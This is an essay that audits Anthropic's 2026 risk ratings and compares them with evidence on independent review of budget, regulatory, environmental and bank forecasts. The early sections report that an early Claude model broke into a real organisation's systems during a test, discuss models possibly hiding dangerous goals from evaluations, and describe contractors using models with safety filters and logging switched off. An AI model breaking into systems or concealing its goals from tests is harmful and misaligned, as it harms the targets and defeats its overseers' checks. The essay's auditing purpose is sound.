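In April, between its company-wide reports, Anthropic also published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Three days later it edited the document to clarify that some passages about risk concerned only failures like those it had found in that model. This made the passages harder to contradict, so the auditor needs both the original and edited versions.

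### What "very low" could mean

As far as thezvi can tell, Anthropic has no strict definition that separates "very low" from "low" or "medium". The February report comes closest to defining them, with two examples. If models couldn't reliably do complex technical work, and people were heavily involved in everything the models did, Anthropic would consider catastrophic sabotage "very unlikely". If models routinely did significant technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do, Anthropic would consider it "highly plausible", depending on the models' goals and how closely the company monitored them.

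These examples help a little, because an auditor can check which of them the company later resembled. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Claude was writing a large majority of the code in Anthropic's production systems by August. That is quite different from the first example, though it doesn't show how carefully people reviewed the code.

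The harm is even harder to observe than the conditions for it. Anthropic counts sabotage as serious if it raises the likelihood of a later global catastrophe by about half or more. If that likelihood was 2%, sabotage that raised it to 3% would count, and nobody could detect the difference afterwards. The rating is a probability, given without a number, that another probability will change. Waiting for the outcome wouldn't help, so the auditor has to check the premises behind the rating.

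### The premises behind the Opus 4.6 rating

| Premise | Checkable later? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models showed no warning signs of consistently pursuing dangerous goals | Yes | Search the records of their use again with better tools |
| Models trained in the same way "in the near future" are relatively unlikely to have such goals | Yes, if Anthropic puts a date on "near future" | Assess the models that followed |
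| Training gave Opus 4.6 no significant incentive towards such goals | Partly | Have other people or models rate the training tasks |
| Anthropic's tests found no evidence of such goals | No, this is a plain test result | – |
| Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests | Partly | Retest an archived copy with newer methods |
| Opus 4.6 was too weak at complex, long-term plans to do ambitious harm under the existing safeguards | Yes | Retest it, and look for users who got more out of it |

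Most of these statements look like descriptions of one model, but the second is an open forecast about models that did not yet exist.

Anthropic documented the third unusually well. It gave an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, the code for its training tasks and asked it to score each task from 0 to 100 for how strongly the task might encourage a model to seek power. No score exceeded 18, although the scoring failed to run on a few tasks. Anthropic published the question and the scoring criteria. A Mythos model did the scoring for the August report, so Anthropic could have it score February's tasks too and check whether 18 was still the highest score.

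Anthropic acknowledged that the first premise, an older model's clean record, supports a new model only if the older one was trained similarly and was not dramatically less capable. Opus 4.6 met that condition because it closely resembled Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview fits it less well, since the August report treats the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as a large jump in capability. An auditor should therefore check that the models are still alike before reusing the premise in a new report.

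METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the Opus 4.6 report in March. It relied partly on evidence that Anthropic didn't have when it wrote the report, that people had used the model for weeks without serious trouble. This was a modest retrospective check, but a few weeks without trouble is weak evidence. A fault that caused two visible incidents a year on average would still cause none in a given month about 85% of the time. The lack of known incidents was also misleading in this case, because Anthropic discovered only in August that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a real organisation's systems during a test in January.

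### The contractors whom the February report missed

The weapons rating was based partly on the premise that safeguards covered the people who could use the models. In February Anthropic listed filters that block dangerous biological requests in real time, and "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions", who are allowed to work without the filters.

The August report revealed a large exception. From May 2025 to April 2026, the blocking filters did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers, according to The Next Web, which quotes the document. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, often too weakly to stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. The setting that turned off the filters also turned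 off the logging that would have flagged the conversations for review. Anthropic now writes that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

The company then had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything the contractors and its own teams had typed on the platforms during those months for signs of harm. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's teams had written 757 of them, and 378 came from exercises in which contractors deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the 378 chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations that could have had either an innocent or a harmful purpose, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers the gap very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

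That is reassuring, but the search was least thorough where it mattered most, among the jobs that involved asking for harmful answers. Anthropic writes that an attacker could probably have got one of these jobs. Their transcripts would have looked like everyone else's, and staff read only 30 of those 378. Even if 34 of the 378 had been genuine misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about 5% of the time. The result also depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 failed to flag.

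In April, an outsider tipped off Anthropic to a second lapse. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, again without the blocking filters. Anthropic cut off this access the day it confirmed the problem.

Judged as a forecast, the February report was wrong about how far its safeguards reached and did not mention the platforms. It is still unclear whether the "very low" rating was correct. No one has found any harm, and the rating rules out so little that even one attempted misuse might have been consistent with it.

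### Which weapons rating Anthropic corrected

Accounts of the correction are easy to misread. The Next Web reports that Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as "low", not "very low" as it had published. thezvi brings up the change while discussing misalignment, but places it in the August report's section on weapons (4.6.1).

The February table contains two ratings for weapons, and neither is a plain "very low". Anthropic had already rated novel weapons, which might be far more destructive than past ones, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", so a change from "very low" to "low" can't refer to that rating. It must refer to the rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapon. In August, Anthropic changed its rating of February's risk from those weapons from "very low but not negligible" to "low".

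The new rating is for the same date as the old one, so it covers the same February models, contractors and filters. Only Anthropic's knowledge of them had changed, which makes this the one change in the August report that directly corrects an earlier forecast.

The August report does give numbers for novel weapons. By thezvi's account, Anthropic puts the chance that a given group will try to develop one at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon at 5–20% per decade. These multiply to between one in 200,000 and one in 500 for each group. Anthropic's overall range is one in 20,000 to one in 50 per decade, which is what ten such groups would produce. The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, and an auditor couldn't tell which end was right from a few years without an attack. But critics can dispute individual figures, and thezvi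 calls the 5–20% far too low.

### The misalignment rating

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with the other change, which raised Anthropic's rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The new rating applies to the models of July, several of which were newer than the February report, so it does not correct the February rating, which could have been right even if the risk was higher in July.

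Anthropic attributed the rise to the recent disclosures of how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. It said its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but it had chosen the higher rating to allow for uncertainty.

A company can be right to raise a risk rating solely because it has become less certain. Suppose a risk is one in 100,000 if the company's argument is correct and one in 1,000 if it is mistaken. If the company is 99% sure of the argument, the overall risk is about one in 50,000. If its confidence falls to 90%, the risk rises to about one in 9,000, even though nobody has refuted any step of the argument. An incident that the company's checks failed to foresee is a good reason to become less confident. It also raises the question of whether the company was too confident in February.

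thezvi doubts that the arguments support "very low" at all. The August report divides its case into eight claims, and the eighth is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low". A total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so if this risk belongs to the total, the total is at least "low" too. Anthropic could answer that it uses the eighth claim to set engineered misalignment aside and rates only the kind that arises by accident. An auditor would then need to record "low" as a rating of accidental misalignment, which is narrower than most readers will have assumed.

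The choice of rating was close. Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 review the draft with access to internal messages and documents, and according to its review, senior people argued both for and against raising the rating. If people with the same evidence disagree about the rating, outsiders shouldn't read much into a one-step change.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could test its reasoning but not the facts it relied on. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions before publication.

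### Automated research, and thresholds that moved

The February rating for automated research, a plain "very low", was the least hedged of the four and the least supported. Anthropic spent about five pages on this risk and 45 on sabotage. If nothing goes wrong, the auditor shouldn't give Anthropic much credit for this rating, because a thinly argued rating can be right by luck.

METR's reviewers had more information than the public did. Their *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists an internal review of the report, some results from monitoring for signs of faster research, and the questions from a staff survey.

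METR (2026) published two versions of its review in May. One assessed the section as METR first received it, and the other allowed for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. METR recommended the first version to readers. An auditor should also use that version, because a section revised later isn't the company's original forecast.

For the August report, METR had much more access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

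That threshold is roughly a doubling of the pace of AI progress because of AI's own contribution. The Next Web reports that Anthropic believed its research had become significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Whether the threshold has been crossed depends partly on the baseline. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, and AI has kept it steady, then AI has doubled the pace compared with a world without it. But this doesn't cross the threshold under Anthropic's policy, which the company revised on 8 July, a week before the date the report covers. Anthropic's reason is that a steady pace gives no sign of the runaway acceleration it is worried about.

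The threshold for novel weapons also changed. It used to cover models that could "significantly help" a capable group, and since May it has covered models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In February Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give such groups any real advantage. In August it wrote that its models may do so but don't meet the new threshold. Those models might have met the threshold as it was worded before May.

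Both revisions may be justified, and Anthropic says the second better reflects the real threat. But thezvi expects the company to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. An auditor can guard against this by scoring each model under both the old and new thresholds and publishing both results.

### What the policy requires

Version 3.4 of the policy, still current in December 2026, requires Anthropic's risk reports to state, for each kind of catastrophe, the risk that remains after safeguards and to discuss whether its models have crossed the relevant thresholds. Anthropic must also indicate where it has redacted text.

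The rule on changed safeguards comes closest to requiring Anthropic to reassess an earlier rating. It also covers temporary lapses, and Anthropic must say what they imply for the overall risk. The filters were off until April, well after the February report, so the rule probably required Anthropic to disclose the gap, but it did not require the company to reassess the rating in that report.

A full outside review is required only if a report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Anthropic decides whether both conditions hold. METR's doubt about the threshold therefore also applies to whether the August report met the first condition. The company's oversight trust can request a review whether or not the conditions hold, but it hadn't done so when the August report came out.

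### Candour or overconfidence

The evidence that Anthropic was candid is fairly strong. It published a correction that it was not required to make, about a gap that outsiders were unlikely to find. It also published Mythos 5's criticisms of the draft, including that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". thezvi, who disputes many of the report's arguments, had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to reveal them all. The main weakness in this evidence is that outsiders don't know what the company left out. Mythos 5 objected that Anthropic had entirely redacted one of the most informative incidents when it could have published a less detailed account.

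The case that the rating was overconfident is at least as strong. The filters had been off for about nine months when Anthropic wrote "very low but not negligible". It could have avoided this mistake by checking which of its own traffic ran without filters, which required no foresight. Anthropic assumed in its rating that it had a complete list of the ways people could reach its models, and it has since conceded that the discovery makes "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. The February rating should also have allowed for such gaps.

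Both readings can be true, since one concerns how Anthropic behaved in August and the other how well it judged the risk in February. The correction also doesn't suggest deliberate distortion. Nothing indicates that the people who wrote the February report knew about the contractors, and a company that wanted to mislead would be unlikely to reopen a rating that nobody was questioning.

It is harder to tell whether Anthropic's ratings generally understate risk. Every change between February and August was an increase, but most involved new models, so the risk itself may have grown. Only the weapons correction compares two ratings of the risk on the same date, and a single miss is weak evidence of bias. If each new report also re-rated the risk as of the previous report's date, using everything the company had learned since, a few years of reports would show whether the corrections nearly always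 go the same way.

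## Whether independent forecasters and reviewers make forecasts more honest

Anthropic wrote its own risk ratings, and METR's reviewers saw the arguments only after the company had drafted them. There is limited evidence that forecasts are more honest when someone with no stake in the release makes or checks them. Researchers who study environmental and regulatory review have mostly asked whether it improves the documents, not whether the forecasts in them come true. The evidence is better for government budgets, where independent bodies probably make forecasts more accurate, but it is less clear that they make them less optimistic.

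### Review before there is an outcome

A company that wants to build a quarry usually pays a consultancy to write the environmental statement. The consultants have a reputation to protect, but they also want the next contract, and the company can switch to a firm that finds fewer problems. I know of no study that compares their accuracy with that of forecasters the developer didn't pay. Independence from the developer certainly doesn't guarantee accuracy, since the biologists who wrongly predicted that Spain's Egyptian vultures would die out weren't promoting a wind farm.

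In the Netherlands, an independent commission of experts reviews the environmental statements for major projects and publishes advice on whether they give the authority enough sound information to decide. Britain's Regulatory Policy Committee gives similar opinions on the impact assessments that ministries write for new rules. Both bodies review these documents before the outcomes are known. I don't know of any study that compared the forecasts they reviewed with what happened.

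In the United States, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of OMB, reviews agencies' analyses of major rules and can send them back. Harrington and Morgenstern found a fair amount of research on the quality of these analyses as documents, but much less on whether they led to better rules. The documents themselves were often poor. Robert Hahn and colleagues examined 48 analyses from 1996 to 1999, all of which OMB reviewed. About 90% put a dollar figure on the rule's costs, but only half put one on its benefits, and a quarter worked out the costs and benefits of an alternative. Hahn's team gave minor rules the same weight as major ones, so the analyses that mattered most may have been better.

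Scott Farrow asked whether OMB's review improved the rules themselves. He compared the cost per life saved of 69 health and safety rules. Agencies eventually dropped all seven rules that OMB had rejected, but these were only slightly less cost-effective than the rules that went ahead. Rules also didn't become more cost-effective between the proposal and the final version. Seven rejections are too few to support strong conclusions, and Farrow's method can't detect whether agencies do better work because they expect a review.

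None of this measures accuracy. The closest thing to a test is OSHA's poor record of forecasting benefits, which includes forecasts for regulations that OMB had reviewed. A reviewer who checks only whether analysts followed the required methods will always approve the assumption of full compliance, because those methods require it.

Timing may matter as much as who does the reviewing. In 12 case studies of EPA analyses, several authors reported that the analysis often began after the agency had picked its preferred option, which put pressure on analysts not to deliver bad news about it. The authors still credited all 12 analyses with lowering costs and five with raising benefits, but most of these authors had worked on the rules or watched closely.

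### How governments forecast their own budgets

Budget forecasts are easier to check, because finance ministries forecast government borrowing every year and the actual figure follows. The government has a reason to be optimistic, since a rosy forecast lets it put off spending cuts and tax rises.

Frankel (2011), in *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications*, collected official forecasts from 33 countries. On average, they were too optimistic about the budget balance by 0.2% of GDP one year ahead, 0.8% two years ahead and 1.5% three years ahead. Forecasts of economic growth were too optimistic by an average of 0.4, 1.1 and 1.8 percentage points over the same periods. An unbiased forecaster's errors would average about zero, even though individual errors get larger further ahead. Frankel attributes the growing bias to greater uncertainty, which leaves more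 room for wishful thinking. In 2001, for example, the White House forecast surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years, but the outlook soon changed to a deficit of about the same size.

South Africa, Canada and New Zealand made forecasts that were too pessimistic on average. Canada may have had a reason to do so, since a government that has promised a balanced budget is less likely to miss its target if its forecasts are pessimistic. Hadzivaskov, Ricci and colleagues, in *Authorities' Fiscal Forecasts in Latin America*, studied six economies from 2000 to 2018 and found no general optimism about the budget balance in most of them.

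In the European Union, the bias depends on how far ahead governments forecast. Beetsma, Busse and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Road to Hell Paved with Good Intentions?*, found that one-year budget forecasts for 27 countries had an average error close to zero. Errors ranged from about 1.75% of GDP too pessimistic in Luxembourg to 2% too optimistic in Greece. Growth three years ahead, however, was about one percentage point lower than governments had forecast, according to SUERF's *Optimism is bad for fiscal outcomes*.

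Frankel also found that a rule can make forecasts worse. Countries that use the euro are supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. During booms, their forecasts became especially optimistic. For every 1% by which output exceeded its trend, they overestimated the budget balance two or three years ahead by about another 0.5% of GDP. Governments seem to have met the target by changing their forecasts, which was easier than changing the budget.

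Frankel's main example of a solution is Chile. Since 2000 its government has had to set a target for the budget balance, adjusted for the state of the economy and the price of copper, the country's main export. Two panels of outside experts decide how far the economy is from its trend and what the medium-term price of copper will be. Ministers still choose how to tax and spend, but they can't justify more spending by predicting that a copper boom will last. Chile's actual budget balance was on average 1.4% of GDP better than forecast a year earlier.

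However, that average covers 1977 to 2009, and Chile introduced the system only in 2000. About two-thirds of the record predates the reform, so the average can't show that the panels removed a bias. The better evidence for Frankel's argument is that Chile's forecasts did not become more optimistic in booms and that the government saved most of its windfall when copper prices rose after 2003, though this evidence covers only one country and one boom.

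### What changed when countries set up fiscal councils

A fiscal council is an independent public body that examines the government's finances, often by making or checking the forecasts behind the budget. *Fiscal Council Dataset* (Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) lists 54 that were operating at the end of 2024. Most are recent, which limits what anyone can learn from them.

Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues (2018), in *Independent Fiscal Councils*, compared forecasts made with and without a council in 27 EU countries, allowing for lasting differences between countries and for shocks that hit every country in the same year. The table gives their main estimates of what changes when a country has a council. The budget figures exclude interest payments and are in percentage points of GDP.

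| Forecast, one year ahead | Change in average optimism | Change in the typical size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | −0.34, could be chance | +0.25, could be chance |
| Budget balance | −0.74, could be chance | About −1, significant in some versions |

A one-point reduction in the size of budget errors is large, about two-thirds of the average error in the sample. The estimate for optimism is much less certain, since its standard error makes it compatible with anything from a fall of 1.8 points to a rise of 0.3.

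The stronger result in the two columns is about accuracy, which is different from honesty. A ministry whose forecasts are 2% too high one year and 2% too low the next has no bias, so a council that halves both errors makes the forecasts more accurate but not more honest.

Beetsma and colleagues suggest why councils seem to affect budget forecasts more than growth forecasts. Many organisations forecast growth, so a ministry that strays far from the consensus will stand out. But few outsiders know enough to forecast the budget, so a council can end the ministry's near-monopoly on budget forecasts.

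In *Does oversight pay off?*, Metz, Ulloa-Suárez and Valencia (2026) use a larger sample of 55 European and Latin American countries from 1998 to 2019. Because countries introduced councils in different years, the economists could compare changes in forecast errors in countries that had just introduced one with changes elsewhere. Errors fell for growth, revenue and spending. Growth forecasts improved within two years, but budget forecasts took four to five. The delay fits the idea that a council needs time to build a reputation before ministers worry about its criticism.

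More accurate forecasts don't necessarily lead to better budgets. *¿Los consejos fiscales inciden en la gestión de las finanzas públicas nacionales?* (Marcano, Sánchez and Puente, 2024) found some favourable effects of fiscal councils on budget balances, but most of its estimates showed no significant influence.

### Whether these countries were different anyway

A government with an honest finance ministry has little reason to resist an independent fiscal council, so the countries that create one may be those that need it least. The Netherlands set up its forecasting bureau in 1945 and Denmark its economic council in 1962. Anyone who simply compared countries with and without councils might mistake the effects of the political culture that produced a council for the effects of the council itself.

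Lasting differences of this kind probably don't explain the 2018 result. In the raw averages, budget forecasts were about 0.7 points less optimistic where a council existed. Comparing each country with itself over time gave almost the same figure, 0.74.

The timing of a council's creation is harder to rule out as an explanation for better forecasts. A country may set up a council after an embarrassing miss, and forecasts tend to improve after an unusually bad year whether or not anybody reviews them. Greece, whose forecasts were the most optimistic in the 2022 study, created its parliamentary budget office in 2010, during its debt crisis. Governments that were reforming their finances also tended to make several changes at once.

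To separate the council's effect from these other causes, researchers need a factor that makes a country more likely to have a council but doesn't otherwise affect its forecasts. Beetsma and colleagues considered political and economic factors, including euro membership and the share of older people in the population, but found none suitable.

EU law offers a partial substitute, since it pushed many governments to create councils. By the 2018 study's classification, 18 of the 39 councils in its worldwide list arose from outside pressure. If these had worked as well as the others, self-selection would be a less likely explanation. The economists compared the two groups, but the sample was too small for reliable results. I think councils are part of the reason errors were smaller, but nobody has shown how much they contributed.

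### What independence consists of

A reviewer can be independent of one forecast and not another. OMB is an outsider when it reviews an agency's forecast of what a rule will cost, but it also writes the president's budget forecasts. Frankel cites research in which OMB's forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment were less accurate than those of the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve. It is therefore more useful to ask whether a reviewer is independent of a particular forecast than to rely on its general reputation.

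A minister who can dismiss a forecaster can influence the forecasts without dismissing anyone. Frankel suggests laws that protect members of an expert panel from being fired, like those many countries have for central bank governors.

A government that dislikes a council's reports can cut the council's budget without changing its legal status. Beetsma and colleagues found that newer councils are more likely than older ones to have safeguards against this, but that some of the newer ones still lack money and staff.

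A reviewer with no access to tax receipts or spending plans can check the government's arithmetic but not the figures behind it. Newer fiscal councils are more likely to have a legal right to information, while older ones rely more on reputation and habit to get it.

**Whether the reviewer can publish over objection**

*Improving fiscal performance through fiscal councils*, an OECD paper, includes unrestricted publication, autonomy and credibility among the conditions for an effective council. A 2024 EU directive requires that councils be able to communicate their assessments publicly and in good time, according to the Hellenic Fiscal Council's *External Communication Strategy*.

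Publishing a fiscal council's assessment doesn't oblige the government to act on it. Bulgaria's council warned that the revenue forecasts in the 2026 budget were too high, repeating advice it had given on the 2025 budget, as BTA's *Fiscal Council* reports. Some governments must either follow the council's view or publicly explain why they don't. Belgium and the Netherlands go further, requiring the government to build its budget on the independent forecast.

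The evidence on which of these features matters most is weak. When the 2018 study replaced "has a council" with "has a council with legal independence" or "with a protected budget", no feature stood out. But Beetsma and colleagues (2022) found that actual budgets turned out better relative to the forecasts in countries where a council produced or assessed the economic forecast and received a lot of media attention. This could mean that the forecasts became more honest, or that governments tried harder to meet them. Gorčák and Šaroch (2022), in *Fiscal Councils in EU Member States*, also single out endorsing forecasts and checking whether governments obey budget rules, but they measured deficits rather than forecast accuracy.

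A fiscal council that makes the forecast probably has more effect than one that only approves it. Rejecting a government's forecast is a drastic step, so a minister can add a little optimism and expect the council to let it pass. Making its own forecasts also gives a council skills that help with the rest of its work. Euro countries may choose either arrangement for their growth forecasts, but only a few have the council make them.

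### Outsiders who repeat the insider's mistakes

Merola and Pérez (2012), in *Fiscal Forecast Errors*, found that the European Commission's and the OECD's budget forecasts for 15 European countries from 1999 to 2007 were no better than the governments' own. The two organizations' forecasts also showed bias and a link with elections, even though neither organization answers to any single finance minister.

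Merola and Pérez explain this by what each side knows. In simplified form, the forecast errors are

government's error = ε + θ

outsider's error, using only public data = ε + ν

where ε is honest error that nobody could avoid, θ is the distortion that the government adds for political reasons, and ν is the extra error from not knowing the government's plans. An outsider can reduce ν by paying attention to the government's forecast, but then takes on some of θ.

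Suppose an outside forecaster expects a deficit of 2% of GDP. The finance ministry knows about an unannounced spending programme and privately expects 4%, but publishes 3%. The outside forecaster knows the ministry is better informed, so it raises its forecast to 3%. The new forecast is closer to the truth, but it repeats the ministry's understatement. Anyone who sees two organisations agree on 3% will trust the figure more than they should.

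Merola and Pérez also describe more direct influence by governments, which are members of these organisations, often see the forecasts in advance and can discuss them with the staff. An organisation that disagrees with a government usually has to explain why, and it may not have enough specialists to do so for every country.

An outside forecaster under no pressure can still make the same mistake as a project's promoter if it shares the promoter's assumptions. SUERF's *Don't blame the government* reports that the European Commission's forecasts of public debt are as biased as those of governments, but attributes much of the error to causes partly outside governments' control, such as wrong forecasts of growth. An independent reviewer could have missed the error in the Japanese wind farm forecasts by relying on the same official figure for how many birds avoid the turbines.

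Finally, a promoter can exploit the rules an honest reviewer has to follow. American politicians have passed tax cuts with expiry dates that they openly planned to extend. Congress's budget office had to assume the cuts would expire on schedule, so its baseline forecast showed only a limited loss of revenue. Frankel, who gives this example, concludes that formal independence is "no guarantee" against optimism.

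These objections are strongest against outsiders with little access, and they don't show that review is useless. A national council with a legal right to see the ministry's figures should start with a smaller ν.

### What carries over to AI developers

Hardly anyone outside the company has the data to make a competing forecast of how often a model will misbehave, which makes it more like a budget forecast than a growth forecast. An independent forecaster could therefore add a lot, but would probably depend on the company for information. Outsiders can avoid that dependence by replaying the public conversations in WildChat, which gives a less precise forecast but one the company can't have shaped.

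It is worth having outsiders write down their forecast before they see the company's. They can revise it after looking at the private data, and readers can see how much they changed it and why. Reviewers who start from the company's draft, as METR's did, will find it harder to say what they would have thought without it.

In the case of Anthropic's contractors, access would have mattered more than expertise. Skill in judging arguments would not have revealed that the filters were off, but someone allowed to ask which traffic ran without them could have found out. I therefore think independent reviewers' right to ask AI developers for data matters more than their right to comment on the report.

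Frankel's result on the euro rule suggests that reviewers should look hardest at ratings just below a threshold that triggers new requirements. If a rating of "high" would delay a release or require expensive security, the company has a reason to find that its model falls just below "high". I know of no evidence that developers let this influence their ratings, but a government with a deficit near the 3% limit has a similar incentive.

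Comparing AI developers that invite reviewers with those that don't will not show how much review helps. A developer that expects to look good has more reason to invite reviewers, and there are too few developers to adjust for the differences between them. A law that introduced review at different times for different developers would allow a fairer comparison, like the one Metz and colleagues made between countries.

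The timing of any benefit is also uncertain. Budget forecasts took four to five years to improve, or four to five annual budgets. If reputation depends on the number of forecasts, a company that publishes a risk report every three to six months could reach the same point in one to three years. If it depends on time, because journalists and officials need years to learn whose warnings to trust, developers will have released and replaced several generations of models before review makes much difference.

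## Whether monitoring, published track records and penalties make forecasts more honest

Required monitoring of construction projects has seldom led to better predictions, even though forecasters who know someone will check their work have a reason to be careful. Banks face penalties for understating their risk, yet they overstated it in calm years and understated it in the financial crisis. Adjusting a forecast for the errors in earlier ones looks more promising, partly because it doesn't depend on the forecaster's honesty.

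### Required follow-up in Canada

Canada's Environmental Assessment Act of 1992 required the authority responsible for a project to consider whether the project needed a follow-up programme and, if so, to design one and make sure it happened. The programme was meant to check how accurate the assessment was and whether the measures against harm had worked. The Act also recommended using the results to improve later assessments.

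Twelve years later, *Towards increasing the utility of follow-up in Canadian EIA* (Noble and Storey, 2004) found little evidence that measuring accuracy had improved methods of prediction. Practitioners had learned more about managing impacts than about forecasting them. The study drew on case studies and didn't compare predictions from before and after the Act, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

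One of their cases is Hibernia, an oil platform built in Newfoundland. The government approved it in 1986, before the Act, but it had a monitoring programme whose stated purpose included checking the social and economic predictions. After allowing for design changes, auditors had 86 predictions suitable for testing. Of these, 67 had no monitoring data and 11 had inadequate data, which left eight with adequate data. The employment forecasts were 215% too high in the first year and much too low in the busiest year, when the project employed 4,019 people instead of the predicted 2,265.

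The bad employment forecast did little harm. The company housed its workers in a camp that it had planned to enlarge if necessary, so the nearby towns saw little disruption. Noble and Storey conclude that the law should require checks of whether a project met its environmental objectives instead of checks of forecast accuracy. Morrison-Saunders made much the same argument from the Australian cases. Irreversible harms are a problem for both arguments.

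Mining companies also have little reason to pay for these checks, because the lessons mostly help whoever builds the next mine. During the review of a nickel mine at Voisey's Bay in Labrador, the federal fisheries department wanted to use monitoring to learn how the ecosystem worked, while the company mainly wanted to detect problems and fix them. An AI developer should gain more from checking its forecasts, since it releases a new model every few months and can learn from its own errors. OpenAI did this when it fixed its simulation software after the GPT-5.4 study.

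Monitoring worked better at Ekati, a diamond mine in the Northwest Territories, where the government made an independent monitoring agency a condition of approval. The agency helped the company improve its monitoring considerably and drew attention to problems such as changing oxygen levels under the winter ice. This is good evidence that an independent agency can improve monitoring and management, but nobody measured whether it improved the company's forecasts.

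### Correcting forecasts by past errors

A published track record can be useful even if it doesn't make forecasters more honest, because other people can use it to correct the next forecast. This is the idea behind reference class forecasting, which the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg developed from work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. People planning a railway tend to think about the details of their own project, but reference class forecasting starts from what happened to similar railways.

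A 2002 study by Flyvbjerg and two colleagues found that nearly nine in ten of 258 transport projects had cost more than forecast. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads, and the estimates had not improved in 70 years. The researchers concluded that promoters were misrepresenting costs to get approval, since people who make honest mistakes should learn from them. But selection could account for some of the pattern. If officials approve the projects that look cheapest, they will tend to pick those whose forecasters underestimated the costs, honestly or not.

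To make the correction, the forecaster collects finished projects of the same type, ranks them by how far their costs exceeded the estimates, and adds an uplift to the new project's estimate large enough to reduce the chance of an overrun to an acceptable level. Under guidance that Flyvbjerg helped write for Britain's transport department in 2004, a rail project needed an uplift of 40% to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% to have an 80% chance. The UK Treasury had already told departments in 2003 to add uplifts for optimism bias, of up to 44% for standard civil engineering and 66% for unusual projects.

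It is hard to tell whether the uplifts reduced overruns in any useful sense. If a railway costs £140 million, it is 40% over a budget of £100 million, and adding a 40% uplift to that budget removes the overrun. The forecast becomes more accurate without anyone becoming more candid or better at building railways. The uplift could also raise costs if managers spend whatever is in the budget. A promoter who knows that officials will add 40% can submit an estimate of £71 million for a project they expect to cost £100 million. I know of no evaluation that separates these effects.

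An auditor could apply the same method to system cards. OpenAI's simulations underestimated the harassment rate by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 in all three releases. Multiplying its GPT-5.4 forecast by that factor would have given 62 to 69 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 63.4. But this correction is valid only while the forecasting method stays the same. OpenAI has since changed its software, so the old errors are of little use for correcting its new forecasts.

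### How regulators penalise banks for bad forecasts

Banks that trade shares, bonds and currencies forecast their own losses every day. The forecast is called value-at-risk, and it is usually the loss that the bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. If a bank puts it at $50 million, it expects to lose more than that on about 2.5 of the 250 trading days in a year. Regulators call each day when the loss exceeds the forecast an exception.

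Regulators use a bank's forecast to decide how much capital it must hold against trading losses, so the bank can save money by forecasting smaller losses. To discourage this, regulators count the days in the past year when losses exceeded the one-day forecast, a check known as backtesting. The original rules, in the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996), multiplied the bank's ten-day forecast by at least three, and by more if there were too many such days. The current rules are in the committee's *Internal models approach*, in force since 1 January 2023.

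| Breaches in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier, 1996 rules | Multiplier, current rules | Surcharge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 | None |
| 5 | Yellow (now "amber") | 3.40 | 1.70 | 13% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 | 17% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 | 22% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 | 25% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 | 28% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 | 33% |

In *Banks' Next Top Model*, Sizova (2021) criticises the new rules for halving the penalties. The largest penalty fell from 1 point to 0.5, but the basic multiplier also fell, from 3 to 1.5, so the surcharge is about the same percentage of the multiplier as before. The multiplier also now applies to a different measure of potential loss.

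The committee used three zones because no single limit on breaches could separate good models from bad ones. An accurate model will have five or more breaches in about 11% of years. A model whose forecasts are exceeded twice as often as they should be will still stay in the green zone 44% of the time. Ten breaches are much stronger evidence of a bad model, since an accurate one would almost never have that many if the breaches were independent.

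Under the 1996 rules, a bank in the yellow zone could avoid the surcharge by proving that its model was sound. The Basel Committee had "no interest in penalising banks solely for bad luck", and it distinguished sudden market changes from errors such as a foreign office reporting its positions wrongly. In the red zone, the surcharge was automatic except in extraordinary circumstances.

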